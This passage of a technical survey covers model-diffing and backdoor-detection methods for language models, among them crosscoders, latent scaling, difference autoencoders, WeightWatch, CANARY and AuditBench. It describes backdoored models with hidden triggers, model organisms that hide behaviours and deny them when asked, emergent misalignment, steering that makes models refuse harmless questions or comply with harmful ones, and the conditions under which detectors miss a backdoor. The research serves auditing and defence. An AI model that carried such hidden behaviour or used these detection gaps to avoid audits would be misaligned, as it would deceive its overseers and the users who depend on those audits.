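- Fine-tuned: x̂ = Σ f_j d_j^ft + c^ft

So each feature has a single strength on each token but two directions, one per model. The original version trains by minimizing this loss, as Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, write it:

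‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σ f_j (‖d_j^base‖ + ‖d_j^ft‖)

The first two terms measure reconstruction error. The last is an L1 penalty, which adds an amount for each active feature in proportion to its strength and to the lengths of its two directions. This keeps most features at zero on any given token.

After training, Minder and colleagues label each feature by comparing the lengths of its base and fine-tuned directions. Their score is 0 if only the base direction has any length, 0.5 if the two are equally long, and 1 if only the fine-tuned direction has any. They call a feature shared if it scores between 0.4 and 0.6, and exclusive to the fine-tuned model if it scores above 0.9. A feature can therefore count as exclusive even if its base direction is almost a fifth as long as its fine-tuned direction.

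Suppose each direction in the running three-direction example is one feature whose length matches its standard deviation. B, whose variance grew sixfold, scores about 0.80 and gets no label. C, whose variance grew fiftyfold, scores 0.93 and is classed as exclusive to the fine-tuned model, although it was already weakly present in the base model.

Unlike a cLVM, a crosscoder needs paired inputs, has thousands of features that are mostly off, and doesn't force any of them to zero in the base model. A feature's direction in the base model can shrink to zero length during training, but only if that lowers the loss.

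This freedom helps with rotated features, which mislead both cPCA and the cLVM. A crosscoder can represent a feature that rotated by 10° as one shared feature whose two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.985. In real models, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that most shared features had nearly matching directions, but some pointed in quite different ones.

### Features that only look new

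The L1 penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive in two ways, the first of which Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature has strength 2 in the fine-tuned model and 0.9 in the base model whenever it is active, and λ is 2. The penalty then lowers each fitted strength by 1, stopping at zero. The fitted strengths are 1 and 0, so the feature looks exclusive to the fine-tuned model, although it is nearly half as strong in the base model.

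The other problem is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits one shared feature into two exclusive ones. If a shared feature has strength 1 and both its directions have length 1, the penalty is 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. Two separate features, one for each model, would each add a penalty of 1 and reconstruct the activations equally well, so the loss is the same for the split as for the correct description. If the concept also appears in only one model on some tokens, the correct description needs three features (one shared and two exclusive), so the split uses one fewer feature in the dictionary.

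Minder and colleagues detect both problems with a check they call latent scaling. They take a supposedly new feature and find the multiple β that best fits its contribution, f_j d_j^ft, to the base activations:

minimize Σ ‖β f_j d_j^ft − y‖² over all tokens

They do the same for the fine-tuned activations and divide the first β by the second. A ratio near 0 means the feature is absent from the base model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. For example, if a feature is active on 1,000 tokens and the base model has the same concept at the same strength on 800 of them, the ratio is about 0.8.

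Two further ratios identify the cause. If the feature helps explain what the crosscoder failed to reconstruct in the base model, the cause is shrinkage. If it helps explain what the crosscoder did reconstruct, other features already represent it in that reconstruction, which suggests decoupling.

### Counting features instead of penalizing them

BatchTopK training removes the L1 penalty and limits the number of active features. In a batch of n tokens, it keeps the n × k largest feature contributions and sets the rest to zero, so an average of k features are active per token. Shrinking a direction no longer reduces a penalty, and splitting one feature into two uses two of the limited active features instead of one.

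Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on five pairs of models. The table shows how many features scored at least 0.9, and how many of those were also substantially present in the earlier model (a latent-scaling ratio above 0.6).

| Fine-tuned model | L1: labelled new | L1: false | BatchTopK: labelled new | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
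| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none to check |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none to check |

BatchTopK didn't reduce the errors just by labelling fewer features. Among the 3,176 highest-scoring features from each Gemma chat crosscoder, 301 of BatchTopK's had ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 of the L1 version's.

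The last two rows are less encouraging. They compare a model that could already chat or reason with a version trained further on a narrower subject, which is closer to what a developer checking an update would do. Minder and colleagues report a false rate of zero there for BatchTopK, but BatchTopK had labelled nothing as new. Latent scaling found no features with ratios below 0.2 in the reasoning model, but it found 13 in the medical model, all of which a developer would have missed by looking only at the lengths.

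The chat features were often easy to interpret. Separate features responded to stereotypes, false statements by the user, requests for harmful instructions, and questions about the model's feelings. About 40% of the exclusive features were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

To test whether the features affect behaviour, the team added them to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's later layers, and compared the predictions with the chat model's own. The higher-scoring half of the 3,176 BatchTopK features closed 50% of the gap in predictions near the start of the response, and the other half closed 6%. The L1 crosscoder's scores did not identify the features with the larger effect. All of a crosscoder's features together closed only 59% of the gap over full responses, and the part of the activations that the crosscoder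 failed to reconstruct closed slightly more, so a search through the dictionary can miss a lot of what changed.

### The same leak in a different model

Labeling a shared feature "new" is the same kind of error as letting a shared factor leak into a contrastive autoencoder's salient code. Both errors make something the base model already did look like a result of fine-tuning. The classifier test for contrastive autoencoders doesn't work here because a crosscoder computes one set of feature strengths for each pair of base and fine-tuned activations, so the classifier has nothing to distinguish. Latent scaling instead tests the base activations directly.

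Leakage in the other direction, where something new ends up among the shared features, is harder to rule out. BatchTopK favours shared features because they help reconstruct both models' activations. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared feature that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, beats an exclusive feature that lowers it by 1.0 in one model. They tried giving each model its own budget of active features, which produced more exclusive features but also more decoupling.

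They also acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the fine-tuned model uses in new situations. In the L1 crosscoder, they found 109 pairs in which a base-only feature and a fine-tuned-only feature had almost the same direction. Some of these were shared features that the crosscoder had split. But about 60% of the pairs were active mostly on different text, so the two models seemed to have the same concept and use it in different places. A refusal feature that becomes active on a wider range of requests would look like this, and the developer would need to know about the change even though the feature isn't new.

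### Competition for space in the dictionary

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found another problem. Exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many of them responded to unrelated kinds of text. The researchers suspected that the dictionary was too small, and tested this on artificial data where they knew the true features. Exclusive and shared features were active about equally often when there were 450 true features and room for 4,096, but exclusive features were active more often when there were 700 true features and room for 1,024.

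A shared feature incurs twice the penalty but also reduces the error in two models, so its net benefit is double. When the dictionary has limited room, a feature exclusive to one model has to cover more text to be included, so it ends up combining several concepts. In simulations by Lopez and colleagues, contrastive autoencoders had the opposite problem, with more leakage when there were too many salient factors.

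As a remedy, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reserved about 10,000 of some 250,000 features for shared structure. These features had identical directions in both models and a penalty only 10% to 20% as large as that on the other features. They captured much of the common variation, and the exclusive features became more specific. In a comparison of a base model with a fine-tuned helpful version, most exclusive features then related to chatbot behaviour or the use of software tools. The researchers call this work preliminary, and their evidence that the features became clearer is mainly qualitative.

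The dedicated-feature crosscoder of Jiralerspong and Bricken reserves some features for each model and fixes their direction in the other model at zero. This makes it more like a cLVM, except that either model can have its own features. The constraint guarantees only that the crosscoder doesn't use a reserved feature to reconstruct the other model's activations. The other model may still contain the same concept, represented by a different feature, so latent scaling remains a useful check.

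### Dictionaries for small changes

Narrow fine-tuning makes the competition worse because the change may add very little to the reconstruction error. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore add a term that rewards predicting the paired difference δ = x − y:

‖δ − Σ f_j (d_j^ft − d_j^base)‖²

The sum includes only the non-shared features, which make up 80% of the dictionary, so shared features can't absorb the change. The training text also includes 200,000 prompts with answers. The base model wrote half of the answers and the fine-tuned model wrote the other half, and both models process all of them. This gives the crosscoder more text that shows the new behaviour, and nobody has to know what that behaviour is.

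The team tried it on ten model organisms, which had learned false facts, a secret word, harmful advice or a love of cats. For each, they took the three features whose lengths differed most in favour of the fine-tuned model, looked at the text that activated them, and used them to steer the model. They judged that the method found a relevant feature in all ten. A crosscoder with reserved shared features succeeded on six, and two BatchTopK versions succeeded on four each. (The list of successes for one of those two appears to contain five.)

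Kassem and colleagues describe the result as a false-positive rate of zero, but failing to find a feature is a false negative. Their comparison of a model with an identical copy of itself is better evidence about false positives. The base direction's share of the combined length was between 0.492 and 0.506 for every non-shared feature, very close to an even split. This test is easy because every paired difference is exactly zero. A copy fine-tuned on harmless text, like the placebo described earlier, would provide a harder and more realistic test.

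They also gave the top examples and two steered answers to a language model that didn't know the training subject. Compared with published results from mean differences, its descriptions scored about the same on false facts and harmful advice, the same on the secret word, and worse on the love of cats. The two evaluations used different procedures, so the comparison is rough. Still, training a dictionary on about 200 million tokens gave no clear advantage over averaging differences on 10,000 texts.

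A dictionary can separate changes that an average would blend, though. In the models trained on harmful advice, one feature controlled the bad advice and another controlled refusals. Steering with the refusal feature made the models refuse harmless questions, and reversing its sign made them comply with harmful requests.

A simpler option is to train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the paired differences δ alone. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares this design with a crosscoder on backdoored models. The autoencoder encodes δ as a few active features and rebuilds it with a single decoder. Anything identical in the two models cancels before training, so the autoencoder doesn't need features for it. The decoder's constant term can represent a shift that is the same for every input.

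In informal experiments on Gemma 2 2B, this approach reproduced the chat model's behaviour better than a crosscoder did. But it never receives the base activation itself, so it can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that became stronger. PCA of paired differences has the same limitation.

### New text or a new model?

Crosscoders and difference autoencoders compare the two models on the same text. In the stage-wise study described earlier, Bricken and colleagues varied the text as well as the model. They started with a dictionary of 256,000 features, trained on the base model and ordinary text, and continued training it in two ways. One introduced the backdoor text first and the backdoored model second, and the other reversed the order. Each feature kept its index during training, so they could measure how much its direction changed at each step.

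The second step of each route is the informative one because one of the two changes is already in place, so any feature that turns is responding to the other. The candidates were the features that turned a lot in both second steps, with cosine similarities below 0.7.

The method produced 169 candidate features for a model trained to repeat a hateful phrase after a particular tag. Claude, Anthropic's language model, flagged 12% of them as related to that behaviour, compared with 4% of randomly chosen features. But the rate was 17% in the control experiment with an ordinary pretrained model, so it isn't evidence that the method found a change in the model. The steering results are better evidence. When the team added one of the candidates, the model produced the hateful phrase without the tag, which didn't happen with the control's features. Setting that feature to zero didn't stop the behaviour;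 the team had to suppress at least ten related features.

They found this method more sensitive than their early crosscoders, which also found the relevant features but didn't separate them from many unrelated ones. But the method requires the fine-tuning text, which a company usually has for its own models and an outside auditor often doesn't.

### A persona that was already there

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) goes furthest in testing whether a difference matters. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on bad answers in one narrow subject starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. The study examined copies of GPT-4o that had learned to give bad advice on subjects such as health and car maintenance, or to write insecure code.

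One study trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's pretraining data and applied it to the model before and after fine-tuning. It kept the 1,000 features whose average activity had risen most on 44 test questions, then added each one to the original model's activations and looked for malicious answers. The ten features that stood out made the original model misaligned when added, and made the misaligned fine-tuned copies behave better when subtracted.

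The strongest feature was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. The increase in its activity separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. Its activity rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, whereas the behavioural tests first detected misalignment at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code.

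The dictionary came from pretraining, so fine-tuning must have strengthened a feature the model already had. A search for features exclusive to the fine-tuned model might therefore have missed it. The ranking also compares averages, which cPCA ignores.

Features that become less active after fine-tuning can matter too. OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the 1,000 features whose activity fell most. One was most active at the marker that begins the assistant's answer. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models, and fewer than 1% of answers were incoherent. Many of the features that best restored good behaviour had little effect when subtracted from the original model. They seem to protect against misalignment, but losing one isn't enough to cause it.

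Wang and colleagues point out that this was a fairly easy audit, because they already knew about the misbehaviour, had questions that provoked it and could grade the answers automatically. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning text, the toxic persona feature and three sarcastic persona features still appeared in the top 100. Someone without the test questions would have had a short list to read, but no way to measure which features caused harm.

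The ranking may also pick up features that merely reflect the subject of the training data. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) adapts the method so that shifts due to the subject alone cancel out, which serves the same purpose as a placebo. It also prioritizes features that rank highly in several subjects. People still make the final selection by choosing features whose descriptions sound relevant.

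### Asking a language model instead

A developer could instead ask a language model to compare the two models' answers. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* tested a version of this approach against one based on a sparse autoencoder. Both methods used answers to 1,000 real user prompts.

In the simple method, a language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, software grouped similar differences, and the language model summarized each group as a hypothesis. The other method ran the answers through a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, and looked for features in it that were active more often on one set of answers than on the other. A language model then checked every hypothesis on 500 new prompts.

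The simple method and the feature-based method were about equally accurate, and their hypotheses applied about equally often, but the simple method's hypotheses were more general. When a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite began using more tables, the simple method reported that the model "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the feature-based method reported more vertical bars and hyphens. The share of answers containing tables had indeed risen, from 0.7% to 13.9%. On a Qwen model trained to give risky financial advice, both methods found the harmful advice, but only the simple method detected that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

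This is a good reason to try the method that needs less compute first, but it isn't evidence against crosscoders. The autoencoder in this test was trained on Llama's activations and analysed only the finished text, so neither method had access to the activations of the models under comparison. The accuracy scores also cover only the differences that a method reported, not those it missed.

In one experiment, the researchers knew what the methods should find. They used a Gemma model trained to assume that its user is a woman, and neither method detected this. Both detected shorter and worse answers, which were real side effects of the training. Few of the 1,000 prompts were likely to reveal the assumption, and the model rarely showed it even on those. The researchers suggest that access to the model's internals could plausibly have exposed it, but they didn't test this.

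## Can contrastive methods reveal a backdoor?

A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger. Contrastive methods can find the resulting change if the data include enough triggered prompts, but an auditor who doesn't know the trigger may have none. An arXiv search found no study that tests cPCA on backdoors, and none of the experiments below uses a cLVM. The closest match in name is *Activation Decomposition and Steering for LLM Backdoor Remediation* (Zhong, Xu and Naseem, 2026), which contrasts more benign with more poisoned settings to steer a model away from bad behaviour, not to test whether it has a backdoor. The evidence therefore comes from related methods, most of which compare two models' weights or their activations on the same text.

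### How much variance a rare trigger adds

Suppose a share p of the prompts contains the trigger, and the trigger moves the fine-tuned model's activations by a distance m along one direction. This adds p(1 − p)m² to the variance along that direction. The table gives the added variance for m = 10.

| Share of prompts with the trigger | Added variance |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 10% | 9 |
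| 1% | 0.99 |
| 0.1% | 0.10 |
| 0% | 0 |

A trigger in 1% of prompts adds less than 1 to the variance along its direction, whereas direction B in the three-direction example gained 5. Whether cPCA ranks the trigger's direction above B depends on how much the base model varied along it. If that variance was 0.01, as for C, the trigger's direction ranks above B for every α above about 5.05. If it was 1, as for B, B scores higher at every α.

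An auditor who knows the trigger can add it to half the prompts and get the maximum of 25, but comparing averages is simpler. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) runs a clean model and a backdoored one on the same triggered prompts and ranks sparse-autoencoder features by how much their average activity differs. cPCA could miss this difference because every prompt has the trigger and the shift may be about the same for all of them. Even a clear difference doesn't prove there is a backdoor. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* points out that a model also learns to recognise the trigger if it sees it in harmless training data, so a fair test needs a placebo model trained on such data.

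In other cases, the auditor has a mixture, such as a log of user traffic, in which some unlabelled prompts contain the trigger. If 1% of the prompts contain it, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of them. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) ran ordinary PCA on the activations of one backdoored model. PCA separated triggered prompts from the rest when the data included 313 triggered prompts, but not when it included 10. They also cite results from AxBench on detecting concepts in text. PCA's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.695 when half the examples contained the concept and 0.038 when 1% did.

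If the data contains no triggered prompts, the backdoor adds no variance, and contrastive PCA can't find it at any value of α. cLVMs, crosscoders and PCA of paired differences also can't detect a change that never appears in their data. The auditor then has to find prompts close enough to the trigger to disturb the model, or examine the weights.

### Clustering poisoned training data

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) presented an early method for unlabelled mixtures. It assumes that the defender has a classifier's training data but doesn't know which examples are poisoned. For each label, the method takes the activations in the last hidden layer, reduces them to ten dimensions, and divides them into two clusters. The classifier assigns poisoned and genuine examples the same label for different reasons, so the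 poisoned ones should form their own cluster.

The clustering step always returns two clusters, even for clean data. To check a suspicious cluster, the defender trains a new model without it and tests whether that model's predictions match the cluster's labels. With 10% of the data poisoned, the method identified poisoned images of handwritten digits with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw images. It also reached 100% accuracy on a set of film reviews. The method uses no background dataset, so it is a search for subgroups within one model rather than contrastive analysis.

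In the tests, the poisoned share p was between 10% and 33%. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.09 when p is 10% and about 0.005, or 18 times smaller, when p is 0.5%. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) cites a study in which activation clustering caught less than 1.24% of poisoned samples at a share of 0.5%. The paper also tests spectral signatures, a related method that scores examples by how far they lie along the main directions of variation. Earlier studies had reported over 90% precision for this method at a 1% share, but in the paper's tests it found none of 8 poisoned samples among 10,000 and none of 20 among 300,000.

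A larger share of poisoned data doesn't guarantee detection either. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), clustering caught none of the poisoned images in a standard image dataset with 10% poisoning. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026) reports that activation clustering removed 4.23% of the poisoned data and 24.39% of the clean data from a set of spoken-command recordings.

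### A difference autoencoder reaches the ceiling

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* compares a difference autoencoder with a crosscoder on a 360-million-parameter model that writes insecure database code when the prompt gives one particular year. The evaluation used 2,500 texts, 500 of which contained the trigger. Each feature counted as active on the 5% of texts where it was strongest, and its score was its F1 multiplied by one minus its false-positive rate.

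The difference autoencoder's best feature scored 0.40 at the main layer tested, which is the highest possible score. A feature could flag only 5% of the 2,500 texts, or 125, while 500 texts contained the trigger. Every text this feature flagged contained the trigger, so it found a quarter of the triggered texts. The result is better than it looks, although the score doesn't measure how well the feature would do with a lower threshold.

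The crosscoder's best feature scored 0.010 when the backdoor came from LoRA training and 0.000 when it came from training all the weights. These scores are suspiciously low, because a feature active on a random 5% of texts would score about 0.08, and the best of 30,720 features should do at least that well. Perhaps most of the crosscoder's features had stopped activating on any input. It was trained on only 250,000 tokens, compared with about 200 million for the Delta-Crosscoder, and it used the L1 penalty, which is known to distort crosscoders. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that crosscoders can't isolate a backdoor, though it is good evidence that a difference autoencoder can.

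The study also used the trigger labels to pick the best feature. An auditor without labels would have to search through thousands of features, and triggered texts would probably make up far less of the data than the 20% in this evaluation. The study had no placebo, so the feature might partly reflect training that made the model sensitive to the year.

### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

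Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, propose a method for auditors who have no triggered prompts to learn from:

1. Take a public model that is assumed to be clean, preferably one related to the suspect.
2. Fine-tune it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations closely match the suspect's at every layer.
3. Run both models on new prompts and measure the difference that remains at the last token.

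The clean model learns to reproduce the suspect's ordinary behaviour, including harmless effects of fine-tuning. It shouldn't reproduce the hidden behaviour, because it gets no examples of it. The imitated behaviour is like the shared factors in a cLVM, and the remaining difference between the two models is like the salient part. But the method scores each prompt separately, so an unusual prompt can stand out however rare it is.

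Prompts that resemble the trigger can stand out too. One suspect model had a backdoor triggered when users expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers scored each of 518 groups of ten prompts by how many standard deviations its average difference lay above that of ordinary prompts. Prompts with the actual trigger scored 204. Prompts about Harry Potter without the obsession scored 6.06, and prompts expressing an obsession with a fictional franchise scored 2.74. A score of 6.06 is very unlikely to occur by chance, but one or two of 518 normally distributed groups would exceed 2.74.

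Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, eight of which had backdoors. In all eight, triggered prompts scored at least 6.98. The method's ranking of the relevant groups, where 1 means that they all came first, scored between 0.40 and 0.85 for the backdoored models, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. The signal was much weaker for political censorship in two Chinese models. In one of them, the sensitive topics scored only 0.85 standard deviations above normal.

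These rankings may somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the researchers specified a few groups by hand to lie close to a trigger. The method also helps less when the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, since no ordinary prompt resembles it. It ranks prompts within one suspect model but sets no threshold for calling that model backdoored. Every model has a highest-scoring group, so an auditor would need scores from clean fine-tuned models to know how often the method raises false alarms.

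### Harmful training data without a trigger

Fine-tuning can also cause harm without a trigger, for example if someone mixes bad medical advice into the training data. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) tests for this contamination using 10 to 30 unlabelled prompts from the relevant subject. The method takes the paired difference at each prompt's last token and passes it through a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model. It then removes features associated with writing style and scores the prompt by the squared length of what is left. A model is suspicious if its average score is much higher than that of clean fine-tuned models.

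Like contrastive analysis, this discounts changes that harmless fine-tuning would also make, but it measures the size of a change rather than finding its direction. Rarity is also less of a problem than with a backdoor, because bad advice in the training data could affect the model's responses to many prompts on the subject.

Parekh reports an AUROC of 1.000 on a Qwen model with 500 million parameters when 1% of its training examples were harmful. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen contaminated case scores higher than a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The abstract gives the same result for four architectures, but the detailed results are weaker. AUROC was about 0.82 for SmolLM2 with 5% contamination, and 0.82 to 0.86 for the Qwen model fine-tuned with a small LoRA adapter. The reported false-positive rate of under 2.5% follows from setting the threshold two standard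 deviations above the clean average.

The score also barely changes with the amount of harmful data. The gap between contaminated and clean models was 3.28 standard deviations at 1% contamination and 3.67 at 20%. Parekh's formula for the detection limit assumes the score rises in proportion to contamination. With the paper's figures, it predicts a gap of only about 0.4 standard deviations at 1%. Some other difference between the contaminated and clean training runs may therefore contribute to the score. But controls with a harmless legal persona and with random tokens produced no signal, so the method doesn't detect just any change in the training data.

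Another team has since obtained weaker results with CANARY. In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran it on four larger models and got average AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.73. They used LoRA, which may explain part of the lower scores.

### Why the weights need no triggered prompts

As we saw, a weight change ΔW alters a linear layer's output for an input a by ΔWa. The singular value decomposition writes the weight change as a sum:

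ΔW = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each term in the singular value decomposition of ΔW responds to inputs along vᵢ and moves the layer's output along uᵢ, with strength σᵢ. Any change ΔW makes to the output is a combination of the uᵢ, even when the input contains a trigger the auditor has never seen. The auditor can therefore list candidate directions without running any text through the model.

This is closely related to PCA of paired differences. If the inputs have covariance matrix C_a, the differences at the layer's output have covariance ΔW C_a ΔWᵀ. If the inputs varied equally in every direction, with variance 1, PCA would return exactly the uᵢ, with variances σᵢ². But ordinary text may hardly vary along the direction that carries the trigger. Suppose one term has σ = 1 and its input has a variance of 4 on ordinary text, while the trigger's term has σ = 3 and an uncorrelated input with a variance of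 0.001. PCA of the differences gives variances of 4 and 0.009, so the trigger's direction is easy to miss, whereas the decomposition of the weights ranks it first because its σ is larger.

Zhong and Raghunathan use this to monitor models. Their method, WeightWatch, takes the top 20 output directions from each of two weight matrices in every layer. It records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between each direction and the activations on ordinary traffic. If new text produces a similarity outside one of these ranges, the monitor flags the text and widens the range. Tracking extremes avoids the problem with variance, because a single triggered prompt can produce a value outside a range.

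The false-positive rate falls as the monitor processes more text. Among n comparable texts, the newest has a 1/n chance of having the highest similarity and a 1/n chance of having the lowest. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so this bound drops to 1% after 256,000 texts. (The actual rate should be lower, since one odd text often breaks several ranges at once.)

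The table shows how often the monitor flagged triggered prompts by the time the model finished its answer.

| How the model was fine-tuned | Triggered answers flagged | False positives on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, five kinds of trigger | 67% to 100% | 0.20% to 0.42% |
| All weights, three kinds of trigger | 56% to 99% | 0.97% to 1.04% |
| Reinforcement learning, five models | 99.8% on average | 0.70% |

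On the five models trained by reinforcement learning, Zhong and Raghunathan also tried a simpler detector, based on how much the two models' activations differed in size. With false positives capped at 2%, it caught between 11.5% and 97.4% of triggered prompts, depending on the model. WeightWatch caught at least 98.7% on every model.

These are strong results for a monitor, but they don't show that an auditor can find a backdoor before someone uses it. In a more open-ended test, Zhong and Raghunathan read the texts that produced the most extreme values in popular chat models. Many of the texts for OLMo were requests to write prompts for image generators, and OLMo's published training data did contain such requests. They acknowledge that this kind of audit can reveal a backdoor only if some of the text contains its trigger.

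### Judging a whole model from its weights

Bao and colleagues tested whether weight changes alone can separate backdoored models from clean ones. Their adaptation of WeightWatch had an AUROC of 0.456, slightly worse than guessing. WeightWatch was designed to flag individual prompts, and they applied it to different weight matrices, so this doesn't directly contradict the earlier results. Their own method compares a suspect model's weight change with those of models whose training is known. It recognised harmful fine-tuning with average AUROCs of 0.91 or higher, but scored 0.232 on backdoors. Adding examples of backdoored models raised this to 0.721, so the method seems to need examples of the kind of backdoor it is meant to detect.

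*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports better detection by comparing a suspect model's weight change with those of clean fine-tuned models. At first the method flagged two of six clean models. After the researchers rescaled all the weight changes to a typical size, it flagged none of the six and still detected all 50 backdoored models in that run. Six clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate, because all six would pass about 5% of the time even if the true rate were 39%.

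A language model can also look for a backdoor by reading a summary of the weight change. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), this approach found most hidden rules of one kind, called redirects, but missed most other kinds.

A broader test uses AuditBench (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a set of 56 models built for comparing auditing methods. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users, and denies it when asked. Only some of these behaviours depend on context in the way a backdoor does.

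*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* applies rank truncation to these models. This method keeps only the strongest term of each weight change and adds it to the base model. The hope is that this term holds the hidden behaviour, while weaker terms hold the effects of the training that taught the model to deny it. The online post *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing* describes the experiment. The truncated model answered 15 prompts that invited it to confess, and GPT-5 used the answers to propose ten possible behaviours. The audit succeeded if one of the ten was correct.

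It succeeded for 85% to 98% of the models trained on documents describing the behaviour, but for only 18% to 38% of those trained on example conversations. Part of the gap probably comes from the models themselves, since Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained on documents are easier to audit in general. It also failed more often on behaviours that appear only in certain contexts, which are most like a backdoor.

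The post gives no false-positive rate. Every AuditBench model has a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark can't show what the method would report about a clean model. An investigator who always makes ten guesses would attribute hidden behaviours to a clean model too. The method also depends on one behaviour being dominant. On another model, which had learned 52 separate biases, the strongest term revealed none of them, and keeping two or three terms revealed three.

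### When the reference has the same backdoor

Comparing two models hides whatever they share. If a trigger moves the base model's activations and the fine-tuned model's by the same amount, the paired difference is zero even on triggered prompts, and there is no gain in variance for cPCA to detect. The table shows what each method needs and how contamination would affect it. Most of the last column is inferred from how the methods work rather than from experiments.

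| Method | What it compares | Reference it needs | Effect of a contaminated reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | Examples with the same label, in one model | None | None, but poisoned examples must be a minority |
| Difference autoencoder | Two models' activations on the same text | Base model | An inherited backdoor cancels out |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | The suspect and a trained imitation | Clean public model | A shared backdoor may leave no difference; one found only in the reference causes a false alarm |
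| CANARY | Filtered differences in suspect and clean models | Base model and clean fine-tuned models | Contamination in the base cancels out; contamination in the fine-tuned models raises the threshold |
| WeightWatch | Weights before and after, then new text with earlier text | Base model and ordinary traffic | An inherited backdoor is missing from the weight change; triggers in the traffic widen the normal range |
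| Rank truncation | Weights before and after | Base model | The weight change doesn't contain the inherited behaviour |

WeightWatch's weakest LoRA result, 67%, is a real example of contaminated traffic. The model's trigger words were common in ordinary chats, which Zhong and Raghunathan think widened the normal ranges. They got a much better result with different trigger words.

An auditor could choose a reference model from another developer, which is less likely to have the same backdoor. But Haselhorst and colleagues warn that two separately trained chat models refuse requests differently even without tampering, and that they have no formal way to distinguish such differences from the effects of tampering. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried their method without a base model, by decomposing the fine-tuned model's own weights. Detection was perfect for some models and nearly random for others.
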